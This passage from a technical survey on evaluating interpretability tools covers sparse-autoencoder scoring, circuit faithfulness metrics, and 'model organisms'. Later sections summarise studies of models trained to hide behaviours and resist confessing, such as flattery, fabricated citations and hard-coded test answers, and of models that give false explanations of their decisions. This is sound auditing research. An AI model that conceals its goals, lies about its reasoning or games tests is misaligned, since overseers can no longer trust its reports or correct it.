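Averaging doesn't offer this protection to someone who wants the most interpretable latents for steering or a circuit. For this case, van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring with new draws and checking that the top lists overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. This threshold is too lenient for short lists, because two top-ten lists from 250 latents overlap 2.6 times as much as expected by chance if they share just one latent.

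### One description for many latents

Even a description with a stable, high score may fail to distinguish its latent from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand, and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covers 101 latents, and 82% of latents share their label with at least one other.

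To measure what a label is worth, McCann computes how much it narrows down the choice of latent. Identifying one of $N$ latents takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n_a$ latents share label $a$, the label supplies

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a .$$

With four latents labelled "plural nouns", "plural nouns", "he" and "she", this gives $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ bits, or 75% of the total. For the real labels it gives 6.65 of 9.50 bits, or 70%. Because bits are logarithmic, the 70% overstates how well the labels identify individual latents. Someone who knew a latent's label and guessed among all the latents that share it would pick the right one 235 times in 722, about a third of the time.

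The collection exaggerates the problem because it pools two models and many layers. A latent for plural nouns in an early layer of Pythia isn't an alternative to one in a late layer of Gemma, and adding the model and layer to each label would remove many collisions. Nearly all of the 15 most common labels also concern grammatical number or gender, so labels on other subjects may collide less often. But some collisions occur at a single site in a single model, including ten latents labelled "she". McCann expects machine-written labels to collide more often than these human-written ones, but didn't test any.

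Detection can't reveal collisions, because the scorer never has to tell one latent from another. Two latents that are active on the same texts and have the same description get the same score, so an SAE with a hundred near-copies of one latent could have the same average score as an SAE with a hundred distinct latents. To fix this, McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which pairs a latent with another that is active on similar texts. The scorer sees one text that activates only the first latent and one that activates only the second, and judges which better fits the first latent's description. A description that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. The proposed settings need about 32 times as many queries as detection, and McCann hasn't yet run the test.

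A proposal that takes less compute is to divide each detection score by the number of latents with the same description. This is too crude, because a perfectly accurate "plural nouns" label would drop from 0.95 to 0.009, far below the score of a wrong description.

### Locating the fault behind a bad explanation

A low score can mean that the explainer missed a pattern, which calls for a better prompt, or that the latent has no pattern, which calls for a better SAE. The distinction therefore matters when two SAEs have similar average scores. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that helps experts tell these cases apart. For each latent, it shows activating texts, descriptions from three explainers and three scores per description.

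Three experts used it on an SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each labelled about 100 latents by hand, and a classifier extended the labels to the rest. By this estimate, 45 to 51% of latents were well explained and 43 to 46% were noisy, meaning their texts had no common pattern. Latents with a pattern that the explainers had missed were much rarer.

The totals are rough. Kim and colleagues checked the labels against a reference set of 233 latents, which one author labelled with help from a language model. The experts' labels had a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the categories) of 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29.

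On the reference set, a rule that used only scores classed 58% of the noisy latents as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy, whereas experts identified 67 to 87% in their sessions. The rule accepted average scores above 0.35, although guessing gives 0.5, so a stricter threshold would probably have done better. The experts were also stricter in general and rejected more latents that are well explained according to the reference set.

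Some faults can't be seen by examining one latent at a time. For example, one latent was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. The descriptions of both latents were accurate, and an expert noticed the arbitrary gap, a case of absorption, only because the tool showed the two latents side by side.

### Random and shuffled SAEs

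If latents without a pattern can get good scores, an SAE that has learned nothing might too. According to Chanin's summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues found that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on autointerp, sparse probing and causal editing. McCann cites a similar 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, in which explanation scores were about as high for SAEs trained on a language model with random weights as for SAEs trained on a real one.

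Chanin's own check gives a milder result. It compares a public 16,000-latent SAE to two broken copies. One has a shuffled decoder, so each latent is active on the same texts but has another latent's direction. The other has random weights and the same average number of active latents as the original.

| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
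| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The random SAE scores worse on every metric here, which seems to contradict Korznikov and colleagues. The baselines may not be equally hard to beat, since a baseline with only some of its weights randomized can still learn by training the rest.

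The first three metrics don't use the decoder, so they can't detect that every direction is wrong. Two SAEs could tie on all three even if only one was useful for steering. SCR does detect the shuffling, despite its other faults. TPP also falls, but with three runs per SAE its drop is about 2.4 standard errors, short of the 2.8 needed for significance.

Random weights reach 0.69 on autointerp and about 0.74 on the two probing metrics. With thousands of random latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any label. If two trained SAEs score 0.79 and 0.81 on autointerp, the 0.02 gap is about 2% of their scores, but about a fifth of the first SAE's gain over random weights.

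## Circuits that are faithful on average but not on single prompts

A latent is at most one part of an explanation, whereas a circuit should account for the whole path from a prompt to the model's answer. To test a circuit, researchers usually run it on hundreds of prompts and report its average faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Scores on single prompts are often far from this average. This may be because the prompts rely on different mechanisms, some of which the circuit covers better than others. The score itself may also be unreliable on single prompts.

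### Finding and testing a circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

The model's attention heads and MLPs form a graph. Each component adds its output to the activation and later components read the sum, so an edge runs from every component to every later one. A circuit is a small part of this graph. Kevin Wang and colleagues found theirs by hand, but most researchers now use automatic methods. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. EAP-IG is much faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges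 at once. It then averages each edge's estimated effect over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

To test a circuit, one runs the model on a prompt but replaces the output of everything outside the circuit. The replacements usually come from sentences with the same wording and other names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". They still carry the information that a name should come next, but not which name. One then compares the logits of the two names in the original prompt. Let $M_i$ be the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name on prompt $i$ in the full model, and $C_i$ the same difference when only the circuit is intact. The faithfulness on that prompt is

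$$100\% \times \frac{C_i}{M_i}.$$

If the full model favours "Mary" by 4 and the circuit favours it by 3.4, the score is 85%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model, and a negative score usually means it favours the wrong one. Some researchers first subtract from both values the difference that remains after replacing the whole model. If that difference is 1, the same circuit scores $(3.4-1)/(4-1)$, or 80%.

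### The indirect-object circuit, prompt by prompt

In the original test, the circuit scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the procedure:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Keep only the circuit's edges, instead of every connection of its components | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
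| Take replacements from one other prompt, instead of an average over many | Lower |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average the replacements over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin "John and Mary", not "Mary and John" | Higher |

The result for edges is awkward because Kevin Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. The circuit typically overshoots the model in the test that best matches their hypothesis.

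The choice of replacement can even change what the score measures. In another task, a model has to name which of three sports a famous player plays. If everything in the model is replaced with averages, it is right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. But it is never right if the replacements come from a prompt about a player of a different sport, because they push it towards that sport.

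Even with a fixed procedure, the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness scores vary widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts. They suspect that such a circuit has partly been tuned so that very high and very low scores balance out, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

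According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the same circuit can fail systematically on some types of input, including benign ones. Systematic failures are more worrying than scattered ones because they suggest that the circuit lacks something those inputs need. But a search for the worst case will also find any prompt on which the score is unreliable, so the result depends on how one measures failure.

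### Averages of percentages

There are two ways to average faithfulness over prompts. One can average the logit differences and then compute a percentage, as Kevin Wang and colleagues did, or compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. These invented results show how far apart they can be:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
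| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Percentage of the averages | 3.03 | 2.73 | 90% |
| Average of the percentages | | | 223% |

Prompt 3 has by far the worst percentage, but the circuit is only 0.4 away from the full model there, closer than on the other two prompts. If the circuit had given −0.3 instead of 0.5 on that prompt, the gap would still have been 0.4, but the percentage would have been −300%. The average of the percentages would then have been −43%, and the percentage of the averages 81%.

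The percentage of the averages is more stable because it is a weighted average of the individual scores:

$$\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i M_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{C_i}{M_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{M_i}{\sum_j M_j}.$$

Prompts on which the model has a strong preference count more, and prompt 3 has a weight of only 1%. On the real data, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher results.

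Errors in opposite directions can cancel in both averages. If the full model has a difference of 4 on two prompts and the circuit has 8 on one and 0 on the other, both averages are 100%. An alternative is to add up the absolute gaps $\lvert C_i - M_i\rvert$ and divide by the sum of the $\lvert M_i\rvert$. This gives an error of 100% for those two prompts and 19% for the three in the table, which reflects how closely the circuit matches the full model in each case.

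Rankings of discovery methods also rely on averages. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG has the best average performance on MIB, a 2025 benchmark of interpretability methods. As with mean AUC and win rate, a method could have the best average even if another method's circuits are closer to the model on most prompts. Counting the prompts on which each method's circuit has the smaller absolute gap would show whether this happens.

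### Tiny denominators

If the per-prompt scores vary because one circuit has to serve many different prompts, a circuit found for a single prompt should score well on it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this. One of their tasks is subject–verb agreement. A prompt such as "The teachers from the cities" calls for a plural verb, and changing "teachers" to "teacher" calls for a singular one. Let $Q$ be the amount by which this change shifts the model's probabilities from one form to the other. They measure a circuit's unfaithfulness as

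$$U = \frac{\lvert Q_{\text{circuit}} - Q_{\text{model}}\rvert}{\lvert Q_{\text{model}}\rvert},$$

so 0 is perfect.

They found a separate circuit of about 826 edges in GPT-2 Small for each prompt. Most of the prompts with this wording had low unfaithfulness, but one scored about 20. On that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had scored 0.27, and adding edges raised the score to about 80. The high scores can't be caused by a shared circuit fitting an unusual prompt badly, because the circuit was found for that prompt alone.

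The measure used for $Q$ is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the circuit's value can differ from the model's by at most 2. For $U$ to reach 80, the denominator $\lvert Q_{\text{model}}\rvert$ can be at most $2/80 = 0.025$. This means that changing the subject from singular to plural hardly affected the model's choice of verb on this prompt, so there was almost no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce.

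When the denominator is small, scores can also jump as edges are added. Suppose two edges contribute 0.30 and −0.29 to a total of 0.01. An empty circuit has an unfaithfulness of 1. Adding the edge that contributes 0.30 raises it to 29, and then adding the other lowers it to 0. A circuit can also match the model by chance at one size and lose the match at the next. To reduce this noise, Wu and colleagues give each circuit the worst score of any circuit at least as large.

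They then checked many prompts and found that high scores go with small denominators. This is weak evidence by itself, because dividing by a small number produces high scores even if the circuits are equally good everywhere. Better evidence is that the undivided gap $\lvert Q_{\text{circuit}} - Q_{\text{model}}\rvert$ tends to be smaller on the same prompts. The circuits with the most extreme scores are therefore often closer to the model than the others.

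The pattern was similar in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, another small open-weight model, and on three tasks including indirect objects, though many of the individual correlations were not significant. For the undivided gap, Wu and colleagues also excluded prompts in the top 30% of each wording's range of $\lvert Q_{\text{model}}\rvert$, because on one task the gap rises with $\lvert Q_{\text{model}}\rvert$ and then falls. This exclusion makes a positive correlation easier to find, but it has less effect on the claim that prompts with small denominators don't have large gaps.

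On weak prompts, the gap shrinks proportionally less than the denominator, so the ratio gets worse. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that when the model responds strongly to a prompt, the most important edges contribute much more than usual, while the many minor edges contribute about the same. In an invented example, the important edges together contribute 0.45 on a strong prompt and the minor ones 0.05, so a circuit with only the important edges recovers 90%. On a weak prompt they contribute 0.06 and 0.04, so the same circuit recovers only 60%, even though the gap falls from 0.05 to 0.04.

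This accounts for moderately bad scores but can't by itself explain a score of 20, because leaving out edges that all push in the same direction keeps faithfulness between 0 and 100%. Extreme scores also require contributions that cancel, as in the example with 0.30 and −0.29, or components that interact.

Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts "largely benign" and recommend the percentage of the averages, which gives weak prompts little weight. This is convincing for outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, but less so for the spread of up to 50 points in the middle half of the indirect-object scores, because that half already excludes the extremes.

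Miller and colleagues also found large variation between prompts for a circuit that completes documentation in Python code. They measured the raw probability of the right answer, which may vary between those prompts for the full model too, so the spread alone doesn't show that the circuit is unfaithful.

### Several mechanisms in one task

Other evidence suggests that a task can hide several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first mixed two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists several objects and the box that holds each one, and the model has to name the object in a particular box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges:

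| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixture of addition and entity binding does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% are in both of the separate circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. It is largely the two circuits combined, yet its average faithfulness is high, so a high average is poor evidence that a circuit describes a single mechanism.

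Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. In the indirect-object task, for instance, they used three people instead of two, or letters instead of names. For each variant they found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a failure only if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The models were GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

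| Task | Transfers in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some losses are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for finding the first object in a list scored 0.93 for faithfulness on its own prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth object. These scores summarise whole test sets, so a few tiny denominators are unlikely to explain the drop.

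The seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and a little more. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

The noise floor accounts for variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. One could set a stricter floor by finding two circuits on separate samples of the same variant, the equivalent of rerunning a probe, and measuring how much worse one does than the other.

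Rai and colleagues also tried to find the groups without knowing which variant each prompt belonged to. They computed edge scores separately for each prompt, clustered prompts with similar scores and found a circuit for each cluster. For all seven pairs that failed in both directions, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, the circuits also clearly worked on different variants. Circuits from random groups of prompts did so in two of the seven, so the advantage is modest. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

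Wu and colleagues also found signs of separate mechanisms, although they consider the extreme scores harmless. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the circuits for single prompts fell into two groups according to the prompt's wording, and the groups shared almost no edges. In one example, they tested a prompt with a circuit found for a differently worded prompt. The probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong form was 0.12 in the full model and 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit, but −0.22 with the other prompt's circuit. This measure involves no division, so a small denominator can't explain the result, but a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

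### Different edges with the same function

Two circuits with few edges in common may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing the words in a task while keeping its form fixed. The model reads a sequence of random words, sees the beginning of the sequence again and has to supply the word that came next. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with three samples per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

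Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, so each band seemed to have some edges of its own. To test whether these edges were specialised, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found in only one. The average gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the band the added edges came from. Edges specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped mainly on rare words.

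Much of the difference between circuits comes from the discovery procedure. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21 to 27% of edges reappeared in all three samples from the same band. But circuits did about as well on test data from another sample as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models. This suggests that the variation missing from Rai and colleagues' noise floor may be small, though the task, models and discovery method were different. It also weakens the evidence that Wu and colleagues' two groups of circuits are separate mechanisms, since low overlap alone doesn't establish that.

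The tests detected real specialisation in a control experiment. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components. The same procedure then found differences in both structure and function. However, their negative result applies only to connections between whole components, so the tests could have missed specialisation at particular token positions.

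They interpret the circuits as different versions of one computation, but the example-level results support a narrower conclusion. In models with at least 160 million parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on whether an answer was right in 78 to 93% of cases, and pairs from different bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band. Word frequency therefore doesn't seem to determine which examples a circuit gets wrong. But the observed agreement is hardly higher than the 79 to 92% or so expected from two circuits with independent errors, given the circuits' average accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96 on their own bands.

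By this rough estimate, the circuits may be interchangeable on average but fail on largely different examples. Computing Cohen's kappa for each pair of circuits would show whether their failures differ this much. If they do, the missing edges may matter only on prompts where the model barely prefers one answer over another, or each circuit may lack a different part of the full computation.

### Testing components or edges

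These results depend on how strict the test of the circuit is. Suppose an attention head sends its output to three later components and the circuit includes only one of those edges. An edge-level test replaces what the other two components receive from the head. A source-level test leaves all three edges intact because the head belongs to the circuit, so the circuit's score includes the contribution of two edges it doesn't contain.

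Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level testing of the edges shared by all five conditions raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. The increase was largest in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%. Someone who ran only source-level tests would conclude that these edges were almost the whole mechanism.

Edge-level testing sometimes gives a higher score than source-level testing. The indirect-object circuit recovers more of the logit difference in the edge-level test, perhaps because some of the excluded edges normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name. But the circuit's logit difference then exceeds the full model's, so the higher score doesn't mean that the circuit matches the model more closely.

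### Separating the two explanations

Tiny denominators better explain scores of thousands of percent and sudden jumps as a circuit grows. When a circuit fails on a whole group of prompts with the same wording, separate mechanisms are the better explanation, especially if another circuit of the same size succeeds on those prompts. The word-frequency results don't contradict this, because those prompts all had the same form.

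For the indirect-object circuit, one could test both explanations on the prompts that Miller and colleagues used. One would first replace each percentage with the absolute gap in logits and see which prompts still stand out. If few do, most of the variation came from the division used to calculate the percentages. If the prompts that still stand out share a wording, one can find a new circuit on half of them and test it on the other half, alongside a circuit of equal size found on a random sample of all the prompts. If the new circuit does clearly better, that would suggest that the original average covered more than one mechanism.

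## Tools tested on models whose rules or hidden behaviours are known

Nobody knows exactly how GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John, so researchers can't check the circuit proposed for it against the true mechanism. They can instead train a model to follow a chosen rule. If the rule depends only on a car's price and colour, researchers know that a tool pointing to the brand is wrong about that model. Such models are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The known answer covers only what the model does, because training on a rule doesn't determine how the network computes it.

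### Hidden decision trees

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to produce 720 models, each of which answers yes or no according to its own decision tree. An input describes a car, a film or a request to an AI system in ten fields, and a tree uses between one and four of them. One tree about policy violations uses three, and it processes one of the inputs like this:

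| Step | Field | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight level | Low | Check logging |
| 2 | Logging | Off | Check estimated risk |
| 3 | Estimated risk | 90 out of 100 | Above 70, so "yes" |

The other seven fields don't affect the answer. For example, raising the user's trust score from 22 to 80 would leave the answer at "yes". Changing the oversight level to "High" would lead to another branch, which tests the same three fields but can have different thresholds and answers.

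If a model states its rule when asked, a tool could seem useful only because it prompted the model to do so. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to explain their answers truthfully, a third to give false explanations, and a third to give none. For the input above, a truthful explanation is that oversight is low, logging is missing and risk is high. A misleading explanation is that the user is unauthorised, the request is complex and the trust score is low, which are all true of the input but irrelevant to the decision.

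In the test, GPT-5.1 sees ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on the same ten inputs, and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The tools include:

- gradient attribution, which measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each field's tokens
- RelP (relevance patching), which modifies how gradients pass back through the network
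- the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the tokens it would predict

The table shows accuracy on the 90 inputs and, for models without explanations, an F1 score for naming the right fields.

| Information used | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations | Right fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
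| With the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| With RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| With gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| With SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| With the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Vote among possible trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |

Asking the model works best if its replies are true, and RelP works best otherwise. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing do not reliably improve on using the inputs and answers alone.

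The method in the last row samples 200,000 trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers and takes a vote among the rest. It doesn't look inside the model, yet it nearly matches RelP on models with false explanations. GPT-5.1 therefore doesn't use all the information in the ten answers, which may explain part of RelP's lead over the baseline. The vote has an unfair advantage, however, because it assumes that the rule is a tree. The F1 scores are better evidence for gradients, because RelP identifies the fields much more accurately than the vote does.

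On models without explanations, the paper's 90% intervals for RelP (79.7 ± 2.1) and the baseline (75.0 ± 2.3) almost overlap. Much of their width comes from differences between the trees, as the baseline's accuracy falls from 94% with one field to 57% with four. A paired comparison would therefore probably show a clearer difference between the two.

### Represented or used

A tool might give "brand" a high score because the input mentions a brand, or because the decision depends on it. To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues took each tool's scores for five fields in 80 car-buying models. They measured how much of the variance in the scores they could predict from the field's name, how much more from its value, and how much more again from whether the field was in the model's rule:

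$$\Delta R^2_{\text{rule}} = R^2(\text{field, value, in rule}) - R^2(\text{field, value}).$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the listed facts predict. The method works because each field matters in some models and not in others. These are invented scores from two tools on two models:

| Field and model | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Brand, in the model that uses brand | 8 | 8 |
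| Brand, in the model that uses colour | 8 | 2 |
| Colour, in the model that uses brand | 2 | 2 |
| Colour, in the model that uses colour | 2 | 8 |

Tool A's scores depend only on the field's name, so they contain no information about the decision. Tool B's scores average 5 for both fields, so they can't be predicted from the name, but the rule predicts them completely.

In the real data, the rule added 56% for RelP and 19% for gradients, and the field's name accounted for 5% or less for each. For the logit lens, the name accounted for 47% and the rule added 2%. For one SAE method, the name accounted for 33% and the rule added 0.2%. The scores of the SAE method in the table of results had almost nothing to do with the name or the rule, so they were mostly noise for this purpose.

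Zhong and colleagues also tested whether each tool's score for a field separates the models that use that field from those that don't. The mean AUC was 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for gradients and about 0.50 for SAEs. The logit lens also averaged 0.50, but its AUC was 0.22 for colour and 0.65 for horsepower. The researchers attribute the 0.22 to a bias towards certain tokens from Gemma's original training. However, a fixed bias would be the same in every model, so on its own it would give an AUC of 0.5. Fine-tuning must somehow have lowered the score for colour in the models that use it, unless the result is due to chance. That is unlikely with about 20 such models.

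Pando suits gradient attribution in one respect, because each field occupies a few input tokens and summing the gradients over those tokens gives a natural score for the field. A hidden goal does not occupy particular input tokens. The SAEs were built for the original Gemma, so they may lack latents for a rule that fine-tuning added.

### Hidden behaviours and an investigator

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, set a more open task. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or making up citations about AI safety. Some models learned the behaviour from transcripts that demonstrate it, others from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate replies that reveal nothing or by using KTO, a method in which they also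 learned from examples of confessions to avoid. This gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model and ends with ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent had 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, always with ordinary chat available as well:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
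| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling replies, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Tools that use its internals helped on some models and did harm on others:

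| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of five tools using internals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

The best tool's average also combines very different results on document-trained and transcript-trained models. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. Its average over all four groups was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on transcript-trained models.

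Results for single behaviours differ even more. With Petri's summaries, the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60 with chat alone. An auditor would do better to run both methods than to pick the one with the higher average.

SAEs gave little benefit overall, but on one model that opposed AI regulation they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. If SAEs made no difference, a gap that large would occur about 1.5% of the time, so one such result among 56 models could easily be luck. The transcript makes a real effect more plausible, because latents about AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. With three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on this model.

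The tools weren't compared on equal terms, however. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) read activations only from 50 fixed, general prompts. A behaviour that appears only in discussions of regulation may have little effect on those activations. The best text-based tools generate new prompts on request and accept hints from the agent.

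### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence often failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool at all, as in two thirds of the runs where it had to write its own prompts for text completion. Having a second model write many varied prompts fixed this, which may explain much of the increase from about 35% to 58%.

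Misleading evidence can also take an agent's time away from useful work. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating them. Agents given Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

An agent can see relevant evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model hard-coded the answers to programming tests and presented the result as a complete solution. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about code and puzzles. A success rate alone can't distinguish a tool that found nothing from one whose clue the agent missed. Distinguishing them requires scoring the tool's raw output separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues did while developing their tools.

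### The same quirk with different training

AuditBench's models may differ in how strongly they show their behaviour, which could make some groups easier to audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They gave each small OLMo 2 or Gemma 3 model one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training recipes and adjusted each until the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often.

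The tools' success still varied widely between recipes. Which recipe made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, and sometimes on whether the model was OLMo or Gemma. Mixing in unrelated text, which should make a quirk harder to find, clearly lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

The most realistic recipe added the quirk to the data for one stage of OLMo's original training, and the resulting models were often among the hardest to audit. Models trained to imitate the answers of a model with a quirk were harder still in many cases. When Szablewski and colleagues trained models this way, the oracle's average accuracy fell from 41.1% to 16.3%. It was 5.6% when the imitated model had learned its quirk through DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

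Random variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences, because changing the order of the training data had little effect. But that check covered only the cake quirk, which the tools rarely found under any training recipe.

These results matter for any average over models. Suppose that a benchmark has $R$ recipes with $m$ models each, that a tool's true success varies between recipes with variance $\sigma_r^2$, and that models with the same recipe vary independently with variance $\sigma_m^2$. If the recipes are a random sample, the variance of the tool's average is

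$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{Rm}.$$

Adding models per recipe reduces only the second term. If both standard deviations are 20 points, four recipes with 14 models each give a standard error of 10.4 points. With 100 models per recipe it is still 10.0, whereas 14 recipes with four models each would give 6.0. So 56 models are much less evidence than they seem if most of the variation is between recipes. Real benchmarks also don't sample recipes at random, and nobody knows which recipe most resembles the way a dangerous behaviour would arise on its own. Separate results for each recipe are therefore more useful than one average.

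### Damage from training

The variation may arise partly because some recipes damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, retrained 80 of Pando's models with DPO, keeping each decision tree the same. The originals scored about 14% lower than the base model on chat quality, and a language model could often tell their reasoning from the base model's. The retrained models were much closer to the base model on both measures.

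They then ran nine tools on both versions of each model. The logit lens tended to improve most on models that had recovered the most general knowledge and chat ability. Its success also rose with general knowledge across 19 models from the Lottery (a rank correlation of 0.76), but those models differ in their quirks and recipes, which could explain the correlation. The Pando result is better evidence because it comes from comparing two models with the same rule.

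The pattern did not hold everywhere. In a new set of 163 models with planted medical biases, models with better chat ability revealed less about a gender bias, while models with better medical knowledge revealed more about a racial one. Tools that used the models' internals helped an auditing agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it harder for the agent to find an age bias. In one case, a steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the agent investigated lithium but never tested whether the patient's age mattered. Wang and colleagues present the link between damage and auditing as a correlation, and these reversals suggest that a tool's score can't be corrected using general ability alone.

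### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

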